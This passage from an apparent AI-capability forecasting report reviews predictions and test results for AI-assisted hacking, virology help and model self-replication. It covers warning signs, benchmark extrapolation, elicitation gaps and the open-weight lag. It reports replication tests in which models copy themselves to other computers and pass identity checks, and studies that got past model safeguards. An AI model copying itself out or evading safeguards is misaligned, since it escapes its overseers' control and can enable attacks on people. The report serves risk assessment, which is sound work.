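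| Fully automated advanced attacks by 2027 | NCSC, May 2025: unlikely | Expert judgement | Unresolved | n/a |
| More attacks through known flaws by 2027 | NCSC, May 2025: almost certain | Expert judgement | Unresolved, with no matching rise by November 2026 | n/a |
| Virology troubleshooting | Surveyed experts: after 2030 | Expert forecast | o3 matched a top team by April 2025 | None |
| Laboratory work by novices | 77 forecasters, 2025: 27% would finish with AI | Expert forecast | 5.2% finished with AI and 6.6% without. Unresolved for 2026 models | n/a |
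| Copying a model to another computer | AISI, April 2025: a weak point | Step-by-step tests | A model released in February 2026 succeeded 81% of the time on an easy target | Ten months, but with no date attached |
| Keeping copies running | AISI, 2025 | Step-by-step tests | Unresolved | n/a |
| Passing identity checks | AISI, April 2025: later models would do better | Step-by-step tests | Unresolved, with no separate score since | n/a |
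| Small models matching GLM-5.2 at spreading between devices | Anthropic, October 2026: by the end of 2026 | Capability trend | Unresolved | n/a |

Half of the twelve cases are wholly unresolved, some because their deadlines have not passed and others because the testers stopped running the test or did not publish the score needed to resolve them.

AI capability arrived earlier than expected in three of the remaining cases, all involving computer work or written answers: the long simulated attack, the hardened network and virology troubleshooting. AI helped less than expected in one, the laboratory trial, which involved physical work. That pattern is plausible, but it rests on four cases, and surprising results probably get more attention than forecasts that came true.

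### What each domain does to a forecast

Cyber forecasters have the most data because testing is cheap. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on the Zero Energy range cost $168 in model use. A METR author puts the cost of Active Site's laboratory trial at $1.9 million, enough for about 11,000 such runs, excluding the cost of building the range. Testers can also repeat the same attack with every new model, and software can usually check whether it worked.

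However, cyber tests quickly become too easy to measure further progress, as Zero Energy did. Forecasters get many measurements over a short stretch of progress, then have to move to a harder test without knowing exactly how much harder it is.

In biology, a large trial produces one comparison for one generation of models, and the results arrive months after the work ends. A single comparison can't show a trend, so forecasters rely on written tests instead. Models have answered AISI's own biology questions better than PhD holders since 2024, but AISI cautions that knowledge alone is far from enough to match the laboratory support a PhD researcher can give.

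Forecasting replication also requires predicting what banks and cloud providers will do. Suppose a model's chance of passing an identity check rises from 10% to 40% in a year, while the provider adds a second check that stops three-quarters of those who pass the first. The chance of getting an account is still 10%, but a forecaster who predicted the model's progress correctly and missed the second check would have expected it to quadruple. Institutions can block a stage that AI has already passed, so one successful test is weaker evidence about the following year than it would be for a purely technical skill.

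### How the warning signs performed

In AISI's network attack tests, occasional success came before reliable success. Mythos Preview finished one range, The Last Ones, in three of ten attempts in April, and by December newer models were finishing a harder range every time. But the period of occasional success can be too short to observe. On Zero Energy, AISI recorded no successes for GPT-5.6 Sol and no failures in the completed runs of the two Astra models. Small tests can also miss occasional success, since testers would need about 300 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing even one success from a model that succeeds 1% of the time.

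Partial progress can give earlier warning because it can rise while the rate of complete success is still zero. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones without finishing, and the next major model finished. In the laboratory, however, partial progress was misleading. Novices with AI were ahead of those without it on 21 of 22 smaller steps, but were no more likely to complete the core workflow. It can also be unclear why a model stalls, since GLM-5.2 could have stopped after step 11 because it lacked a hacking skill or because it was poor at long-term planning.

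The amount of human help fell between the two attacks that Anthropic documented in 2025, and about seven months after the second, a model completed a simulated network attack without any help. This suggests that a drop in human help may be a warning sign, though different attackers carried out the two attacks. Google DeepMind's more exact measure of help fell by 15% between two models in 2024, but without later results the public can't tell whether that drop was a useful warning.

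Near-perfect scores on narrower tests have a mixed record as an early sign that AI will soon complete a simulated full attack. In November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard single-skill challenges but completed none of the simulated full attacks. Five months later, another company's model completed one of AISI's simulated attacks. In AISI's tests, however, the narrow scores gave no advance warning, because AISI reported near-perfect results on its longest narrow tasks for the same two models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, that were the first to complete a simulated attack.

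A high score at one stage can also be a poor guide to performance at the next. Z.ai, the Chinese developer of GLM-5.3, published scores for finding flaws and for turning them into working attacks. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on a test of finding flaws, just ahead of Claude Mythos 5's 83.8%, but 54.4% on a test of building attacks, against 78.0% for Mythos 5. In a timed test of attack development, GLM-5.3 completed 130 tasks and Mythos 5 completed 247.

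Cost per success has no value until something succeeds, so it can be used to forecast only what comes after a first success. The cost of finding software flaws fell in spring 2026, and record numbers of fixes followed, but by November there had been no matching rise in attacks.

Repeating a cheap run helps only if the run has some chance of success, so a low cost per run does not imply a low cost per success. On narrow tasks that both models always solved, AISI found that DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, a saving of 98%. A full range run with DeepSeek V4-Pro was also cheap, but the model never finished The Last Ones.

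In virology, progress in harmless work was an early sign. A model first beat PhD holders on AISI's private biology questions in 2024, at least a few months before SecureBio published o3's score. But AISI mostly shared such results with governments and companies at the time, so many of the experts who predicted that AI would reach the virology threshold after 2030 could not have used them.

In cybersecurity, programming tests showed the general direction but missed the jump of April 2026. Mythos Preview was well above AISI's hacking trend, yet AISI calculated that adding it to METR's software data shortened the doubling time only from 4.2 to 4.0 months. The estimated growth rate also depends on which harmless tasks are measured. *BRIDGE* (2026), which uses models' successes and failures to estimate how long tasks would take people, found a doubling time of about six months across several sets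 of software and professional tasks. A six-month doubling time means 16-fold growth over two years, compared with about 52-fold at 4.2 months.

### Predicting agents from general benchmarks

Some researchers try to predict how well AI agents will do from general trends, without waiting for the agents to be built. The most direct test of this idea is by Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*. They compared six methods. The one they chose works in two steps:

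1. It uses a model's release date to predict its Elo rating, a score based on which of two models' answers people prefer. The relationship is a straight line.
2. It uses the Elo rating to predict a benchmark score. This relationship is an S-shaped curve, because scores can't fall below 0% or rise above 100%.

To measure the error, the researchers divided 38 models into four groups by release date. They fitted each method to the earlier models and used it to predict the scores of the best models in the next group. The chosen method had a root-mean-square error of 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 for predicting scores directly from release dates. The most accurate method, with an error of 8.2 points, replaced Elo with a summary of each model's results on other benchmarks, but those results were not available for every leading model.

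An error of 9.5 points is small for a broad benchmark but large for an attack chain, where a few points of reliability per step can greatly change the chance of finishing. Pimpale and colleagues measured this error on six tests of general knowledge, reasoning and following instructions, none of which has an agent work through a task, and some of the test periods were only two months long. The error in forecasting hacking agents a year ahead could be much larger.

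They then applied the method to agents. For January 2026, they forecast scores on the hacking benchmark Cybench of 55% with their own simple software and 66% with the best public set-ups. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored about 60% in late 2025, between the two forecasts. That is encouraging, but Sonnet 4.5 was not the strongest hacking model of its time, so the forecasts may have been somewhat low. Their best guess for when scores would reach 90% was December 2026, with a 95% interval from April 2026 to April 2029, which is too wide to help a defender much in deciding when to act.

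Two later papers examine what underlies agents' overall scores. *PACE* (2026) argues that fixing software requires planning, writing code and checking it. Cheaper tests already measure these skills separately, so their results should predict an agent's success. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) estimates each agent's ability and each coding task's difficulty. In one experiment, it trains a predictor on three benchmarks and tests it on a fourth. The paper judges the predictions by how well they rank likely successes above likely failures. A good ranking could suggest which task AI will complete next, but it would not give the success rate or the date.

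Performance on an individual stage is harder to predict than average performance across many tasks. Pimpale and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Owen, which found that overall performance on a large collection of tasks was predictable but performance on single tasks was not. The stages that matter most for forecasting also tend to be those where every model has so far scored zero.

A string of zero scores is hard to extrapolate because an S-shaped curve is nearly flat at the bottom. A forecaster who has only zeros can't tell how far along the flat part the models are, or how steeply the curve will rise. Suppose one model succeeds in 1% of attempts and another in one attempt in a million. Ten attempts will probably produce ten failures for both. If the odds of success double every four months, the first model will reach a 50% success rate in a little over two years, while the second will take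 more than six and a half years.

More attempts narrow the range of plausible success rates only slowly. GPT-5.1 failed all 85 of its attempts at Palisade Research's replication test, which is still consistent with a true success rate of up to about 3.5%. GPT-5.4, released four months later, succeeded 33% of the time. That could have been a tenfold improvement from about 3%, or more than three-thousandfold from 0.01%. The data can't show which, and the two would imply very different rates of progress.

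### Late warnings from weak elicitation

If testers don't elicit a model's best performance, it appears to reach a given level later than it really does. Pimpale and colleagues measured this effect on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing software. With their simple set-up, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the tasks, while the best public set-up known to use the same model solved 62.2%. They forecast that leading models would reach 90% around March 2026 with strong elicitation, nearly two years earlier than without it (January 2028).

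A small gap between weak and strong set-ups doesn't show that testers have found a model's limit. For Cybench, the two forecasts for January 2026 differed by only 11 points. Pimpale and colleagues think this is probably because far less effort had gone into improving results on it.

A small token budget can cause a similar delay. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months* describes a study by Lyptus Research, which found that GPT-5.3 Codex had a hacking time horizon of 3.1 hours with two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million. That increase is about 1.8 doublings, so at the study's recent rate of one doubling every 5.7 months, someone using the smaller budget would notice about ten months late that models had reached 10.5 hours.

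The delay can grow over time. AISI found that recent models benefit disproportionately from more tokens, so a fixed low budget hides more of a new model's ability than of an old one's, making progress look slower as well as later. Updating the test to use the best available methods gives a better estimate of present danger, but a less clean trend than keeping the test the same.

Weak elicitation may be realistic for amateur attackers, who also tend to use models badly. It is less realistic for groups like the one Anthropic caught in 2025, which had built software to direct Claude through much of an intrusion. Once somebody publishes a better set-up, less skilled users can copy it too.

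### The open-weight lag as notice

Developers can't control an open-weight model after releasing it. But open-weight models lag behind closed ones, so a closed model's result gives everyone else some warning before access widens, even if nobody predicted that result.

In October 2026, Epoch AI put this lag at six to seven months in cybersecurity (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, scored 160 on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Mythos Preview, also from April, scored 165. They caution that some models' scores come from only a few tests.

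Estimates of the gap agree fairly well once their starting points are clear. Epoch AI counted back from October, while AISI's July estimate of four to seven months compared release dates. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) covered GLM-5.3 in mid-August, and counting from then gives a gap of about four to five months. The Lyptus study found a gap of 5.7 months.

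In July, AISI warned that open-weight models might not repeat the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, but evidence since then suggests that they largely did. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), written for Anthropic and published in September, reports that GLM-5.3 had strong abilities to build complete attacks on software, like Mythos Preview. Anthropic competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, and Epoch AI's scores place the model slightly below Mythos Preview. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, provides independent support. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November. AISI found that it matched Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June, on three new ranges, though neither finished AISI's hardest range. AISI concluded that the gap between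 open-weight and closed models had broadly held.

Anthropic used the lag by limiting access to Mythos Preview so that selected defenders could look for flaws before attackers had a similar model. The defenders had enough time to find thousands of flaws, but this did not protect users who were still waiting for a fix. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October report in which GLM-5.3 turned published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the update.

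The protection from safeguards ends with the lag. AISI found that experts needed about 40 times as much effort to trick one closed model into helping with biological misuse as they needed for another released six months earlier. Gains like that don't carry over to a model that anyone can modify. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, and none of those techniques worked on the protected Claude models they tested.

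The useful warning time is often shorter than the lag, because it starts only when outsiders learn what the closed model can do. AISI published its Zero Energy results almost three months after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. If the lag is six to seven months, nearly half of it had passed by then. OpenAI's own Critical rating was an earlier warning, but it did not include the evidence about complete attacks.

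The lag also differs between skills, which a single figure doesn't show. Epoch AI put the general lag at four months in May 2026, shorter than its October figure for cybersecurity. On a test of reasoning about furniture assembly, the lag was about seven months. It can also differ between stages of the same attack. According to Z.ai's figures, GLM-5.3 caught up with Mythos 5 at finding flaws within about two months of Mythos 5's release, but remained well behind at turning them into attacks. People could therefore download help with one stage long before equally good help with the next.
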